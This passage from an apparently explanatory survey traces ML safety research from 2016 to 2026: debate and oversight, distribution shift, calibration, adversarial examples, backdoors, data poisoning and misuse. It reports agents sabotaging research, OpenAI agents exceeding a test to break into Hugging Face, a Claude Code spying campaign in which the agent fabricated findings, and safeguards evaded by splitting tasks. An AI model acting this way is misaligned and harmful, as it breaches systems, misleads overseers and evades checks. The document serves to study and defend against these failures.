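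The other explanation is that *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* neglected scalable oversight. In the same month, September 2021, Wu and colleagues published their work on summarizing books, which described training models on tasks that people struggle to evaluate as a major challenge. They called this problem scalable oversight and credited the term to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds AI safety research, also kept human feedback as a topic in its 2021 call for proposals. The 210-entry bibliography of *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* includes neither the 2017 paper on human preferences nor the 2020 work on summaries, although Schulman, a co-author, worked at OpenAI, where much of this research took place.

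The first explanation fits the checking of finished answers, but the second fits training better. Nothing in the 2021 paper, including honesty, replaces the question of how to train a system well when true evaluations are scarce. To reward a model for honest answers, developers must be able to recognise them, which is again an oversight problem when the questions are beyond their own knowledge.

### Oversight research in 2025 and 2026

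Researchers continued to work on debate under its original name. By 2020, they had identified the problem of obfuscated arguments, in which a dishonest debater presents a long argument that contains an error but doesn't know where the error is. The honest debater may be unable to find it either, although both can tell that the conclusion is suspect. This weakens the claim that lies are harder to tell than to refute. In 2025, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed a protocol that avoids the problem under certain assumptions about how stable the arguments are.

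In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) consider an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Theirs depends on four claims: the agent has become good at debate, success at debate makes it mostly honest, it stays honest during use, and the setting can tolerate some errors. The argument relies on debate to train for honesty, so it joins two subjects that the 2021 paper placed in different areas.

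In the theoretical paper *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) study how little of a debate a judge needs to inspect. Inspecting less would help people supervise many debates, but it would not help a judge who misunderstands or resists the decisive point.

Recent work has returned to the human weaknesses that worried Irving and colleagues. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026), a project with the Australian AI Safety Institute, questions whether honest debaters are enough. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) gives debaters instructions that fix their evidence and conclusion and vary only the style of reasoning between them. This design is useful because a judge whose verdict changes with the style is not responding to the evidence. The 2018 digit experiment could not have revealed this weakness because its debaters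 had no style of reasoning to vary.

Overseers can also read the reasoning that many current models write out before they answer. This helps only if the written reasoning shows what the model is doing. In September 2026, OpenAI said that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning had become harder to monitor.

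## Distributional shift, rare events and anomaly detection

People can oversee a model more efficiently if it indicates when it is likely to be wrong, but many models do not. A speech recogniser trained only on clean recordings does very badly on noisy ones, yet it is often highly confident in its wrong transcriptions. Amodei and colleagues report that some of them had seen this in their own speech systems.

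"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" gave examples of the damage such errors could do. The cleaning robot might use harsh factory cleaning materials in an office, or wash an office pet with soap because it has never encountered a pet before. A medical classifier might give a wrong diagnosis with such high confidence that nobody flags the case for a doctor. An agent controlling a power grid might overload the grid because it wrongly classifies a region as short of power.

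The 2016 goal was for a model to cope with unfamiliar data, or to detect when it could not and then act conservatively or ask a person for help. By 2021, this had become three separate problems: robustness to rare events, anomaly detection and calibration.

### Importance weighting

Suppose engineers train a speech recogniser on recordings of which 10% are noisy, but half of their customers' recordings are noisy. If it gets 5% of quiet recordings and 30% of noisy ones wrong, its error rate is 7.5% on the engineers' mix of recordings and 17.5% on the customers' mix.

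Importance weighting can recover the second figure without any labelled recordings from customers. Each example counts in proportion to how much more common its kind is in use than in training:

weight(x) = p*(x) ÷ p₀(x)

Here p₀(x) is the density of the input x in the training data, and p*(x) is its density in use. A noisy recording gets a weight of 0.5 ÷ 0.1 = 5, and a quiet one gets 0.5 ÷ 0.9 = 0.556. The weighted error rate is 0.9 × 0.556 × 5% + 0.1 × 5 × 30% = 17.5%, which matches the error rate in use. Engineers can also retrain the model with the same weights on the recordings, so that errors on noisy speech count for more.

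Problems arise when the training data contain few examples of the kinds of input the model will later receive. The table shows a hypothetical case in which the engineers have 1,000 labelled recordings and half of all recordings in use are noisy, so the true error rate is 17.5% in every row.

| Noisy share in training | Noisy recordings expected in 1,000 | Weight of each | Standard deviation of the estimated error rate |
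|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 5 | 2.7 points |
| 1% | 10 | 50 | 8.6 points |
| 0.1% | 1 | 500 | 27 points |

In the last row, there is a 37% chance that none of the 1,000 recordings is noisy, in which case the estimate is about 2.5%. If exactly one is noisy and the recogniser gets it wrong, the estimate jumps to about 52.5%.

With continuous data the decline is even steeper. If p₀ and p* are bell curves of equal width whose centres lie one standard deviation apart, 1,000 weighted examples carry as much information as about 370 ordinary ones. At two standard deviations the equivalent is 18, and at three it is less than one. Amodei and colleagues warned that the variance is very large or even infinite unless the two distributions are close, so the method works worst for large shifts, which are the most dangerous.

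Importance weighting also assumes covariate shift, meaning that the frequency of inputs changes while the relation between an input and its correct answer stays the same. This assumption fails if, for example, the same sound stands for different words in the new customers' accent. Engineers usually lack the labelled data from the new setting that they need to test the assumption, so a violation would produce another silent failure.

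### Assuming less about the world

A different approach is to make assumptions about only some aspects of the data, accepting that nobody can write down a complete model of it. Amodei and colleagues called these partially specified models and looked for them mainly in econometrics, the branch of economics that deals with statistical methods.

Amodei and colleagues gave the example of a variant of linear regression, y = w·x + v, where v is noise. The engineer assumes only that the noise averages zero at every value of x. This is enough to find w from the training data, and the same w gives the smallest squared error even if the distribution of x changes completely. Econometricians had developed many tools based on this principle, including instrumental variables and the generalised method of moments. In 2016, Amodei and colleagues acknowledged that it was an open question whether such tools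 could handle something as complicated as speech or vision.

Unsupervised risk estimation assumes still less, because it only tries to estimate how often a model is wrong on unlabelled data. Suppose two classifiers answer the same yes-or-no questions, make errors independently, and have the same error rate e. They disagree when exactly one of them is wrong, which has probability 2e(1 − e). If they disagree on 18% of new unlabelled inputs, and both do better than chance, e must be 10%.

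This is attractive because it could work even when the new data look nothing like the old. The model need not give good answers on the new data, as long as its estimated error rate comes out high. But independence is a strong assumption for two classifiers trained on similar data. If both make the same mistakes, they never disagree, and the calculation gives an error rate of zero.

The 2016 discussion also covered what an agent should do once it notices that it is in an unfamiliar situation. It could ask a person, but there may be no time, and it may not be clear what to ask. An agent that can move around has other options, such as moving closer to a speaker it cannot hear, or trying a risky chemical reaction in a controlled setting first. Amodei and colleagues considered this mostly unexplored, and it received little attention in later benchmarks.

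### A baseline for detection

Four months after the 2016 agenda, *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) took up the second half of the agenda's goal and cited the agenda as a motivation. A neural network classifier usually ends with a softmax step, which turns its raw scores into probabilities that add up to 100%. The paper's detector treats an input as suspicious if the highest of these probabilities is low.

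The method works even though the probabilities are badly inflated, because it compares them across inputs. When Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a network that classifies handwritten digits, it assigned an average probability of 91% to whichever digit it chose. The network is usually even more confident about real digits, so a lower probability still helps distinguish noise from digits.

They measured success by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen familiar input scores higher than a randomly chosen unfamiliar one. Guessing scores 50%, and a perfect detector scores 100%.

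| Familiar data | Unfamiliar data | AUROC | Average confidence on unfamiliar data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small colour photographs (CIFAR-10) | Photographs of scenes | 95% | 72% |
| Handwritten digits | Random noise | 90% | 91% |
| Handwritten digits | Printed characters | 85% | 92% |
| Posts on 15 newsgroup topics | Posts on 5 other topics | 75% | 65% |
| *Wall Street Journal* text | Weblogs | 61% | 93% |

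The detector did worst on weblogs, whose style is close to newswire. Poor detection may be harmless if the network handles weblogs well, but a small difference can also matter a great deal, and a weak detector misses it.

Five years later, *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credited the paper that introduced this method with coining the term "out-of-distribution detection". The survey described the method as a general-purpose baseline that was still nontrivial to surpass, which suggests that progress had been slow. In the same year, Hendrycks and colleagues wrote that detectors for large images still could not reliably recognise random noise as anomalous if they had not seen it before.

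### Corrupted photographs

Work on the first half of the goal, good performance on unfamiliar data, also moved towards shared tests. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, which applied 15 kinds of corruption, such as blur, snow, fog and camera noise, to the validation images of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. Each corruption came at five levels of severity, and networks were meant to be tested on the corruptions without having trained on them.

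Two scores summarise the results. The mean corruption error (mCE) divides a network's errors on corrupted images by those of AlexNet, an older network, and averages over the 15 corruptions. The relative mCE does the same with the increase in errors from clean to corrupted images. Suppose corruption raises an old network's error rate from 44% to 79%, and a new one's from 24% to 60%. The new network makes fewer mistakes on corrupted images, but its error rate rises by 36 points, one more than the old network's.

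| Network | Error on clean images | mCE | Relative mCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5% | 100 | 100 |
| ResNet-50 | 23.9% | 76.7 | 105.0 |
| ResNeXt-50 | 22.9% | 68.2 | 88.6 |
| ResNeXt-101 | 21.0% | 62.2 | 80.1 |

From AlexNet to ResNet-50, error on clean images fell by nearly half, but corrupting the images still added about as much error as before. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that better accuracy explained most of the apparent gain in robustness. The results for two ResNeXt networks are more encouraging. The larger network was only slightly more accurate on clean images but clearly more robust, so size improved robustness by more than accuracy alone explains.

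Adding altered examples to the training data, known as data augmentation, also helped. When a ResNet-50 was trained on extra copies of the photographs in altered artistic styles, its mCE fell from 76.7 to 69.3 with no change in the network's design.

### Shifts outside the laboratory

Adding synthetic fog to photographs is a convenient test, but most systems face other kinds of change. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) collects ten datasets with shifts from real applications. In one, a model learns to find tumours in tissue slides from some hospitals and is then tested on slides from another. In others, the camera, country, year or author of the text changes.

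WILDS, a 2021 benchmark, distinguished between settings that are new to the model, such as an unseen hospital, and groups that were present in the training data but too rare to affect average accuracy much. Its satellite image dataset combines both, because the test images come from later years and researchers score each region separately. A model trained to classify land use was right 55.3% of the time in the Americas and 32.8% of the time in Africa, a difference that an average over all regions would have mostly hidden.

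On all ten datasets, models trained with standard methods performed substantially worse after the shift, and existing methods designed for shifts did not close the gap. Success on artificial tests did not reliably carry over to real data either. Koh and colleagues cite earlier findings that models can withstand image corruptions but not a change of dataset, and that one method that improved performance on a standard image collection consistently reduced it on satellite images.

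WILDS doesn't show how often distributional shifts reduce performance, because Koh and colleagues included only datasets in which the shift caused a large drop. They left out several candidates in which it made little difference, including object recognition for self-driving cars in different places.

Pretraining on broad data offered another route to robustness. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, learned from images paired with text from the web instead of from a fixed list of labelled categories. On several altered versions of ImageNet, it lost much less accuracy than ordinary classifiers that did about as well on the original photographs. CLIP may have learned more general features, or its web data may already have included so many sketches, odd angles and bad photographs that these tests were hardly a shift for it.

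The difference may not matter to a user whose case appears on the web, but it matters for events that nobody has photographed. The idea also predates the model. In 2016, Amodei and colleagues suggested training on many distributions in the hope that a new one would cause less trouble, and one of them had already found that this worked for speech recognition.

### Black swans and competent errors

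Hendrycks and colleagues narrowed the first half of the 2016 goal to the most extreme cases, which the writer Nassim Taleb calls Black Swans. One example is the Flash Crash of 2010, when automated trading systems overreacted to unusual market movements, set off a feedback loop and briefly erased about a trillion dollars of stock value within minutes.

Importance weighting handles changes in proportions, such as noisy recordings becoming more common. A Black Swan may have no examples in the training data to upweight, in which case p₀(x) in the formula above is zero or close to it.

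Ordinary objects present the same difficulty because they can appear in a long tail of situations, each of them rare. A stop sign may be tilted or half hidden, appear on a shirt or an open gate, or be held upside down by a traffic officer, and a driver should ignore it in some of these cases. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, even models trained on internet data and petabytes of driving footage were not robust to such scenes. They also doubted that matching human performance would be enough, because the 2008 financial crisis and COVID-19 had shown how badly groups of people handle rare events.

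"Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" (2021) called for tests with harsher shifts, simulated disasters, and environments in which a random shock permanently changes what happens next. It also called for models that adapt quickly after deployment, because designers cannot anticipate everything during training.

The discussion of robustness in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021) added the idea of a competent error, in which a system correctly carries out the wrong routine. For example, an automated assistant may know how to find flights and pay with a credit card, but book a flight to the wrong destination. Later researchers use the related term "goal misgeneralisation" when a system's abilities carry over to a new situation but its goal does not.

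A competent error differs from the failures that ImageNet-C measures, where a blurred photograph makes a network worse at its task. An assistant that bought the ticket would do more harm than one that became confused and failed to complete the payment. Competent errors are also harder to detect, since the assistant may be justifiably confident about each step. The 2016 power-grid example, in which an agent skilfully sends power to a region that does not need it, resembled a competent error, but Amodei and colleagues did not treat it as a separate type.

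### Warning the operators

The second half of the 2016 goal, that a model should detect when it is performing badly, had been split into two problems under the heading of monitoring by 2021. Anomaly detection is about unusual inputs and behaviour, while calibration is about how far to trust a particular answer. An input can raise one problem without the other, since a strange photograph may be easy to classify and an ordinary medical scan may be ambiguous.

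In 2016, researchers typically pictured a model that could detect the limits of its own knowledge. Hendrycks and colleagues instead pictured an organisation with human operators, modelled on nuclear power plants, aircraft carriers and air traffic control. Such organisations have been relatively good at avoiding catastrophes with dangerous machinery, and their operators need timely warnings.

Operators who hear too many false alarms stop paying attention, a problem known in hospitals as alarm fatigue. Suppose 1 input in 1,000 is anomalous, and a detector catches 90% of anomalies but also flags 5% of normal inputs. In 100,000 inputs it raises 90 correct alarms and 4,995 false ones, so fewer than 2% of its alarms are real. AUROC does not reflect this, because it does not depend on how rare anomalies are.

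Hendrycks and colleagues wanted anomaly detectors to raise few false alarms and miss few anomalies. They also wanted detectors to help explain where an anomaly came from and to distinguish dangerous anomalies from nuisances. On their own rough scales, they gave anomaly detection the highest mark for importance and tractability, the latter meaning that they expected a large research effort to make progress.

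### Calibration

One common measure of how far a model's stated confidence departs from its actual accuracy is the root mean square (RMS) calibration error:

RMS calibration error = √( average of (accuracy at confidence c − c)² )

The average covers all the model's predictions. Say a forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain on 50 days and a 90% chance on another 50, and it rains on 35 days in each group. The 70% forecasts are exactly right, and the 90% forecasts are 20 points too high. The error is √(0.5 × 0² + 0.5 × 0.2²) = 0.14, or 14 percentage points.

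If it rained on 70 of 100 days, a forecaster who gave a 70% chance of rain every day would have a calibration error of zero without being able to tell a wet day from a dry one. A well-calibrated model is therefore not necessarily accurate, but people can use its confidence to decide how much weight to give its answers and when to overrule it.

By 2021, researchers had already improved calibration on data similar to the training data, and Hendrycks and colleagues saw unfamiliar data as the greater challenge. Amodei and colleagues had proposed a very similar experiment in 2016, which was to train a speech system whose confidence would remain accurate on noisy and accented speech even if its transcriptions did not. Hendrycks and colleagues extended this aim to language models, proposing that they attach sensible confidence to whole paragraphs or state it conditionally, such as 60% if some other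 event happens and 25% if it doesn't.

### From econometrics to safety engineering

The goals of the two agendas overlap far more than their tools do. In 2016, Amodei and colleagues hoped to find assumptions weak enough to be true but strong enough to support statistical assurances about how often a model would fail. They also wanted machine learning systems to satisfy contracts in the software sense, meaning specifications of how a component will behave under stated conditions. They pointed out that the usual contract for a trained model is extremely brittle, because it guarantees good performance only if the data never change.

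The 2021 sections on robustness and monitoring rely on benchmarks, data augmentation, simulated data and lessons from organisations that run hazardous machinery, rather than on importance weighting, the method of moments or unsupervised risk estimation. Researchers can apply this approach to a huge neural network without writing down the density of its inputs, which nobody knows how to do for photographs or web text. However, it provides less assurance, because good scores on ten benchmarks support no definite conclusion about how the network will perform under a shift they don't cover.

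Large models probably encouraged this change, since Hendrycks and colleagues remark that data and parameter counts largely determine many systems' performance. But the change began before GPT-3, with the detection baseline in 2016 and ImageNet-C in 2019. Dan Hendrycks co-wrote the papers introducing both and then led the 2021 agenda, so the new emphasis also reflects his research interests.

### Does capability bring robustness?

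Separate research on robustness may be unnecessary if better models cope better with unfamiliar data anyway. The ImageNet-C results already gave some support to this view, because models with lower error on clean images also tended to have lower error on corrupted ones.

*Safetywashing*, which Hendrycks also co-wrote, provides a more systematic test. It ranks many models by general capability and by safety benchmark scores, then measures how closely the rankings agree. For image classifiers, it uses ImageNet accuracy to measure capability.

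ImageNet-A is a set of unaltered photographs that classifiers often get wrong. Accuracy on it had a 97.9% correlation with ordinary accuracy, so the objection is right here, at least about how classifiers rank. A researcher could have gotten a better score by waiting for a better classifier.

Calibration gave the opposite result, but only with a suitable measure. The RMS calibration error had a correlation with accuracy of just 15.2% for image classifiers and 20.1% for language models. With the Brier score, another common measure, the figures were 98.5% and 95.5%. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probabilities and what actually happened, and it splits into two parts:

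Brier score = average of (accuracy at c − c)² + average of accuracy at c × (1 − accuracy at c)

The first part of the Brier score is the square of the RMS calibration error. The second shrinks as a model becomes more accurate, whether or not its confidence is justified. A model that is right 60% of the time and always reports 60% confidence is perfectly calibrated, and its Brier score, where lower is better, is 0 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. An overconfident model that is right 95% of the time but always reports 100% confidence scores much better, at 0.0025 + 0.0475 = 0.05.

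The further training that turns base language models into more useful chat assistants may have worsened their calibration. Chat models had an RMS calibration error 11.5% higher on average than base models.

These correlations are limited evidence about safety. They compare models with one another and do not show that the best one is good enough. A system that correctly handles 99.99% of stop signs may top every ranking, but a fleet of cars using it that passes a million signs a day would still get 100 of them wrong. ImageNet-A consists of difficult photographs, so its result is weak evidence about Black Swans such as financial crashes or pandemics. The language models in the comparison, such as Llama 3 and Mixtral, are from 2024 or earlier, so the correlations may be different for 2026 systems.

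*Safetywashing* leaves out anomaly detection, citing a lack of well-established benchmarks. OpenAI's delay in tracing the Hugging Face attack to its own agents suggests that progress in capability does not by itself solve anomaly detection, since the agents' skill did not help their operators notice them.

The objection is weakest for mistakes that a system carries out competently. A more capable travel assistant may misunderstand its user less often, but when it chooses the wrong destination, it is more likely to complete the booking.

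## Adversarial attacks, backdoors and malicious use

Average accuracy is a poor guide to how a system will perform when an attacker chooses its inputs. If a recogniser gets one stop sign in 10,000 wrong, the failure does little harm while it stays rare, because most cars will never meet that sign. But an attacker who finds out what is special about the sign can print copies and put them up all over a city.

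In 2016, Amodei and colleagues left the study of attackers to others, naming security and abuse as related topics. In an appendix to their 2021 agenda, Hendrycks and colleagues marked six of their twelve problems as ones that would reduce hazards from "adversaries and deception": adversarial robustness, anomaly detection, representative outputs, hidden functionality, proxy gaming and cybersecurity. Each of the agenda's four areas contains at least one of these problems.

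### Small changes to an image

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) defines an adversarial example as an input that is close to an ordinary input, by some measure of distance, and that the model misclassifies.

For images, researchers usually measure the distance with a p-norm. A computer stores a colour image as a list of numbers, three for each pixel. If x is the original image and x′ the altered one, the attacker has to stay within a budget ε:

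‖x′ − x‖ₚ = ( sum over all numbers i of |x′ᵢ − xᵢ|ᵖ )^(1/p) ≤ ε

With p = 2, the norm is ordinary straight-line distance. As p grows, the largest single change counts for more, and at p = ∞ the norm is the size of that change alone. A common budget for small colour photographs is 0.031 with p = ∞, where each number runs from 0 to 1. The attacker may then shift every number by up to about 8 steps out of 256, which a person would not notice.

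Random noise of this size rarely matters, but a change chosen by an attacker does. A very simple classifier might multiply each of the 3,072 numbers in a 32 × 32 photograph by either +0.01 or −0.01 and add up the results. If noise moves every number up or down by 0.031 at random, most of the effects cancel, and the total typically changes by about 0.017. An attacker who knows the weights can move every number by the same amount in the direction that raises the total, which then changes by 0.95, about 55 times as much. Real networks are more complicated, but an attacker can still calculate the gradient, which gives how much a slight change in each number affects the network's error, and follow it in small steps.

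### Broken defences

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference. All nine papers claimed robustness against an attacker who knows the whole network, and none offered a mathematical proof. Seven of the defences relied on disrupting the gradient, for example by adding randomness or a processing step with no usable gradient. Such a defence looks strong because attacks that follow the gradient fail, but the images that would fool the network still exist. Athalye and colleagues adapted their attacks to this and got around six of the seven defences completely and the other one partially.

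They also list signs that a test of a defence has gone wrong. An attacker who is allowed to change an image without limit can turn a picture of a cat into one of a dog, so every classifier should fail every time. If a classifier still labels some images correctly, the attack used in the test was too weak, and the measured accuracy is not evidence that the defence works.

The two defences that did not spoil the gradient used adversarial training, in which engineers generate adversarial examples while the network learns and train it to classify them correctly. In effect, they choose the weights that minimise the worst error an attacker could cause within the budget, averaged over all training images. The better of the two correctly classified 47% of small colour photographs under attack with the budget above. An ordinary network correctly classifies about 95% of such photographs when they are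 unaltered. Adversarial training was also hard to apply to larger images, and it gave only limited protection against changes measured by a different norm.

By 2020, researchers were testing their defences much more carefully. Almost no defence papers in 2017 reported an attack designed for the defence in question, but about a third did in 2018 and nearly all did by 2020. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues examined whether the defences had improved too. They took thirteen from three leading conferences and circumvented them all, using simpler attacks than those in the original papers. When they contacted the teams that had built the defences, one did not reply and all the others acknowledged that the attacks worked.

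Tramèr and colleagues chose the thirteen papers to illustrate different ideas, not at random, so the failure of all thirteen defences can't be used to estimate how often defences fail in general. They also allow that some of the techniques may have merit in another form. But they chose the papers before they knew the results and reported every result, so selective reporting doesn't explain why all thirteen failed.

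Part of the explanation is that an attacker needs only one method that works, whereas a defender has to show that no method does, an asymmetry that Athalye and colleagues point out. Experiments cannot show that every possible attack fails. A defender can instead try to prove that no change within the budget can alter the answer, though such a proof covers only the budget it assumes. Hendrycks and colleagues list better proofs of this kind, called certifications, among their research directions.

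### Attacks outside the budget

Nicholas Carlini co-wrote both of these studies and later the 2021 agenda, with Hendrycks and others. In the agenda, they accept that simplified problems help research, but they think the field concentrated too much on small p-norm changes, the problem the two studies had made famous, and they ask researchers to look beyond it.

Their main reason is that few attackers have to work under such a limit. Malicious software has to get past a detector, but it need not resemble any harmless program. Someone who uploads a copyrighted picture can rotate it to avoid detection. The p-norm is also a poor measure of how different two pictures look to people. Moving a checkerboard with squares one pixel wide by one pixel to the side changes every pixel value by 1, the largest change possible, although the picture looks the same. A defence that holds for ε = 0.031 gives no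 assurance against such a shift.

Hendrycks and colleagues want tests that include changes people can see and attacks whose form the defender does not know beforehand. The second demand is harder to meet because adversarial training needs examples of the attack. They call robustness to unforeseen attacks fairly neglected, even though adversarial robustness is the only one of their twelve problems that they place among the ten most researched topics at leading conferences.

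They also thought standard tests made the defender's job harder than it sometimes is. A self-driving car has several cameras, so an object that fools one of them may look inconsistent to the others. If a company keeps its model private and only lets people send queries, it might be able to defend the model against attackers who can make few or no queries.

Adversarial attacks were a known problem before large language models. Researchers had shown by 2013 that tiny changes to an input could fool neural networks, and Amodei and colleagues cited attacks on machine learning systems in 2016. Larger models therefore cannot fully explain why adversarial robustness joined the list. It probably also mattered that Carlini, a co-author, specialises in such attacks, and that the definition of the field had widened to include harms that did not start with poor design.

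The way people use the models has changed since 2021. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, a preprint from ETH Zurich, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) tested six commercial models that accept both images and text, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4.2. Across hundreds of attempts, slightly altered images made a model mistake one person for another, or accept a picture that a content filter should stop, between 22% and 100% of the time. The team used techniques about a decade old and prepared the images on publicly available models, without access to the inner workings of the commercial ones. Keeping those workings private therefore gave less protection than Hendrycks and colleagues had hoped it might.

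Critics had long asked why an attacker would bother with invisible changes to an image when a sticker or an odd photograph would do. In their preprint, Zhang and colleagues reply that people now ask chatbots whether a news picture is genuine or which of three watches to buy, and believe the answer. An invisible change helps the attacker in these cases because the user sees an ordinary picture and has no sign that the model is describing something else.

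This kind of attack changes only what a model perceives, so it cannot make an honest model contradict something the model can look up. For example, a model with access to current news will not confirm a false report of a death just because of an altered photograph. Newer models have already replaced some of those tested. Success with images also does not show how easily attackers can manipulate the same models through text.

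### Backdoors

A backdoor is a hidden response that an attacker builds into a model during training. The model behaves normally until an input contains a trigger the attacker chose. Hendrycks and colleagues give the example of a face recognition system at a building entrance that admits anyone wearing a particular piece of jewellery.

An attacker puts a backdoor into a model deliberately, whereas an adversarial example exploits an unintended flaw in an honestly trained model. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) expected backdoors to remain a threat even if researchers solved the problem of adversarial examples. Neural networks are meant to treat inputs with particular properties differently, so a backdoored network has not malfunctioned in any technical sense.

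In one demonstration, a backdoored recogniser for American road signs mistook a stop sign with a certain sticker for a speed limit sign, while its accuracy on signs without the sticker fell by less than 1%. A customer who tested it on ordinary signs would have had no reason to suspect a backdoor. Testing for the trigger is impractical without some clue to what it is. Even a patch of 4 × 4 squares, each black or white, can have 65,536 patterns, and the customer wouldn't know that the trigger was a patch.

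Gu and colleagues then retrained the backdoored network to recognise Swedish signs, as a developer might do to avoid training a new one. The backdoor survived in a weaker form, and the trigger reduced accuracy by 25% on average.

In these experiments, the attacker controlled the training. In *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, Carlini and Terzis (2021) studied models of the same type as CLIP and assumed a weaker attacker, who could only slip a few examples into someone else's training data. Researchers call this data poisoning.

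| Aim of the attack | Poisoned examples | Share of the data | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misclassify one chosen image | 3 of 3 million | 0.0001% | 40% |
| The same, with a larger dataset | 15 of 15 million | 0.0001% | 20% |
| Misclassify any image with the trigger | 300 of 3 million | 0.01% | 50% |

Comparable earlier backdoor attacks had needed to poison about 1% of the training data. At the earlier rates, an attacker would have needed to alter around a million images to affect CLIP, which Carlini and Terzis considered unrealistic. One person with some social media accounts could manage a few hundred. The poisoned models were about as accurate as clean ones on ordinary images, so testing their accuracy on those images would not have revealed the attack.

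In the first two rows of the table, the share is the same, but the attack succeeded half as often on the larger dataset. This is a reason for caution in extending these figures to bigger datasets, although each figure is based on 32 models, so some of that difference may be chance.

Training on web data may have made CLIP robust to unfamiliar photographs, but it also makes poisoning possible. Companies collect pictures and captions in such quantities that nobody reviews them, so anyone who posts on the web can contribute to the training set.

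Hendrycks and colleagues are also concerned that more and more systems derive from a single upstream model. An attacker who wants to reach 1,000 companies has to poison 1,000 datasets if each company trains a model on its own data, but may need to poison only one if they all adapt the same pretrained model. Here large pretrained models did make an older problem worse, but only in degree, since Gu and colleagues were already worried in 2017 about image networks that developers downloaded and adapted.

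Reuse could also help defenders, because one careful inspection of the upstream model, if it worked, would benefit everyone who builds on it. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest contests in which some researchers plant backdoors and others try to find them. They also suggest developing methods to remove backdoors or to spot poisoned data before training.

The sites that distribute models are another weak point, as the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 showed. An intruder who replaced a popular model could affect everyone who downloaded it afterwards.

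### Malicious use

A person with harmful aims can misuse a model that works exactly as its designers intended, without fooling it or tampering with it.

Amodei and Steinhardt, who had helped to set this topic aside in 2016, returned to it within two years. They co-wrote *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (February 2018), a report with 26 authors, led by Miles Brundage and Shahar Avin. It covered threats to digital, physical and political security, predicted that AI would make existing kinds of attack cheaper and new kinds possible, and urged researchers to consider how others might misuse their work. The omission in 2016 therefore looks like a decision about the scope of one paper rather than a judgement that abuse was unimportant.

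Hendrycks and colleagues cite the 2018 report and treat misuse as a technical problem. They expect that people might eventually use machine learning systems to manipulate the public, help develop new weapons or carry out cyberattacks. Developers soon learn to recognise and block familiar methods, so malicious users have a reason to keep changing theirs. The agenda puts misuse under anomaly detection because a filter built from past cases will miss a new method. A detector that finds an anomaly should switch the system to a safe fallback and refer the case to a person. Hendrycks and colleagues also warn that malicious users may use machine learning against the detector.

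In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude Code, its programming agent, to try to spy on about 30 organisations, and had broken into a few of them. The company estimated that the AI did 80–90% of the work, a figure that is hard for outsiders to check, while people made a few important decisions. The operators pretended to work for a legitimate security firm and divided the campaign into small tasks that looked harmless individually. The agent sometimes overstated its findings or made them up. Anthropic closed the accounts and informed the organisations affected.

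An anomaly detector that looks at one request at a time is poorly suited to catching such a campaign. Suppose an attacker is 1.2 times as likely as an honest user to send each request. A single request is then very weak evidence of an attack. If the requests are independent evidence, an attacker is about 237 times as likely as an honest user to send a given set of 30, and about 9,100 times as likely to send a given set of 50. If 1 account in 10,000 belongs to an attacker, the chance that the account is malicious is about 2% after 30 such requests and 48% after 50.

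A company can detect more by linking requests, but it may have to wait until much of the work is done. Attackers can respond by spreading the requests over several accounts. Security professionals with permission to test a network make many of the same requests as spies, so even strong evidence of hacking is weaker evidence of a crime.

### Safety and security

One can object that these problems belong to computer security, which has its own researchers and methods, and that an agenda covering both security and accidents gives less guidance than one about accidents alone. Attacks and accidents also call for different reasoning. An engineer can estimate how often fog will confuse a camera, but an attacker who learns of the weakness will exploit it whenever that is useful. Remedies can even conflict, since a model that does exactly what its user wants would avoid accidental misbehaviour but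 would also help a criminal.

Amodei et al. and Hendrycks et al. both compare a system trained to maximise a proxy to an attacker on that proxy. This comparison is the usual argument that adversarial attacks are relevant to accidents. If it holds, a network that supplies a reward has to withstand a search for its errors similar to the one attackers run against image classifiers. Researchers tried for years to make classifiers withstand that search, with little success, so those failures would be evidence about accidents too.

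This is a good argument for including adversarial robustness, but the comparison is imperfect. Developers control training, so they can stop it early or weaken the optimisation when the proxy begins to fail, but nobody can do that to an attacker. The argument also doesn't cover abuse, where the model need not be exploiting anything. A more practical reason to include abuse is that the company running a model can see how people use it, and often nobody else can.

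Alignment work would not have prevented the deceptions that Zhang and colleagues describe either. Their models honestly reported what they perceived, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that training a model to refuse harmful requests is irrelevant to this kind of attack.

Whether an incident is an accident or an attack can also depend on whose perspective is taken. The break-in at Hugging Face was an accident for OpenAI, because its agents went far beyond the test it had set them, but Hugging Face had to deal with it as an intrusion.

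## Emergent capabilities in large models

Developers have to know what a model can do to prevent its misuse. In 2016, Amodei and colleagues could mostly take this knowledge for granted, because the accidents they worried about happen when a system does its intended task in a harmful way. Nobody expects the cleaning robot in their examples to have abilities unrelated to cleaning.

By 2021, designers could no longer safely assume that they knew what their models could do. Hendrycks and colleagues observe that the limits of early models were often easy to know, since a network trained on handwritten digits can do little except classify them. Recent large models, however, often had abilities that their designers did not notice at first. Hendrycks and colleagues call the dangerous ones "emergent hazardous capabilities".

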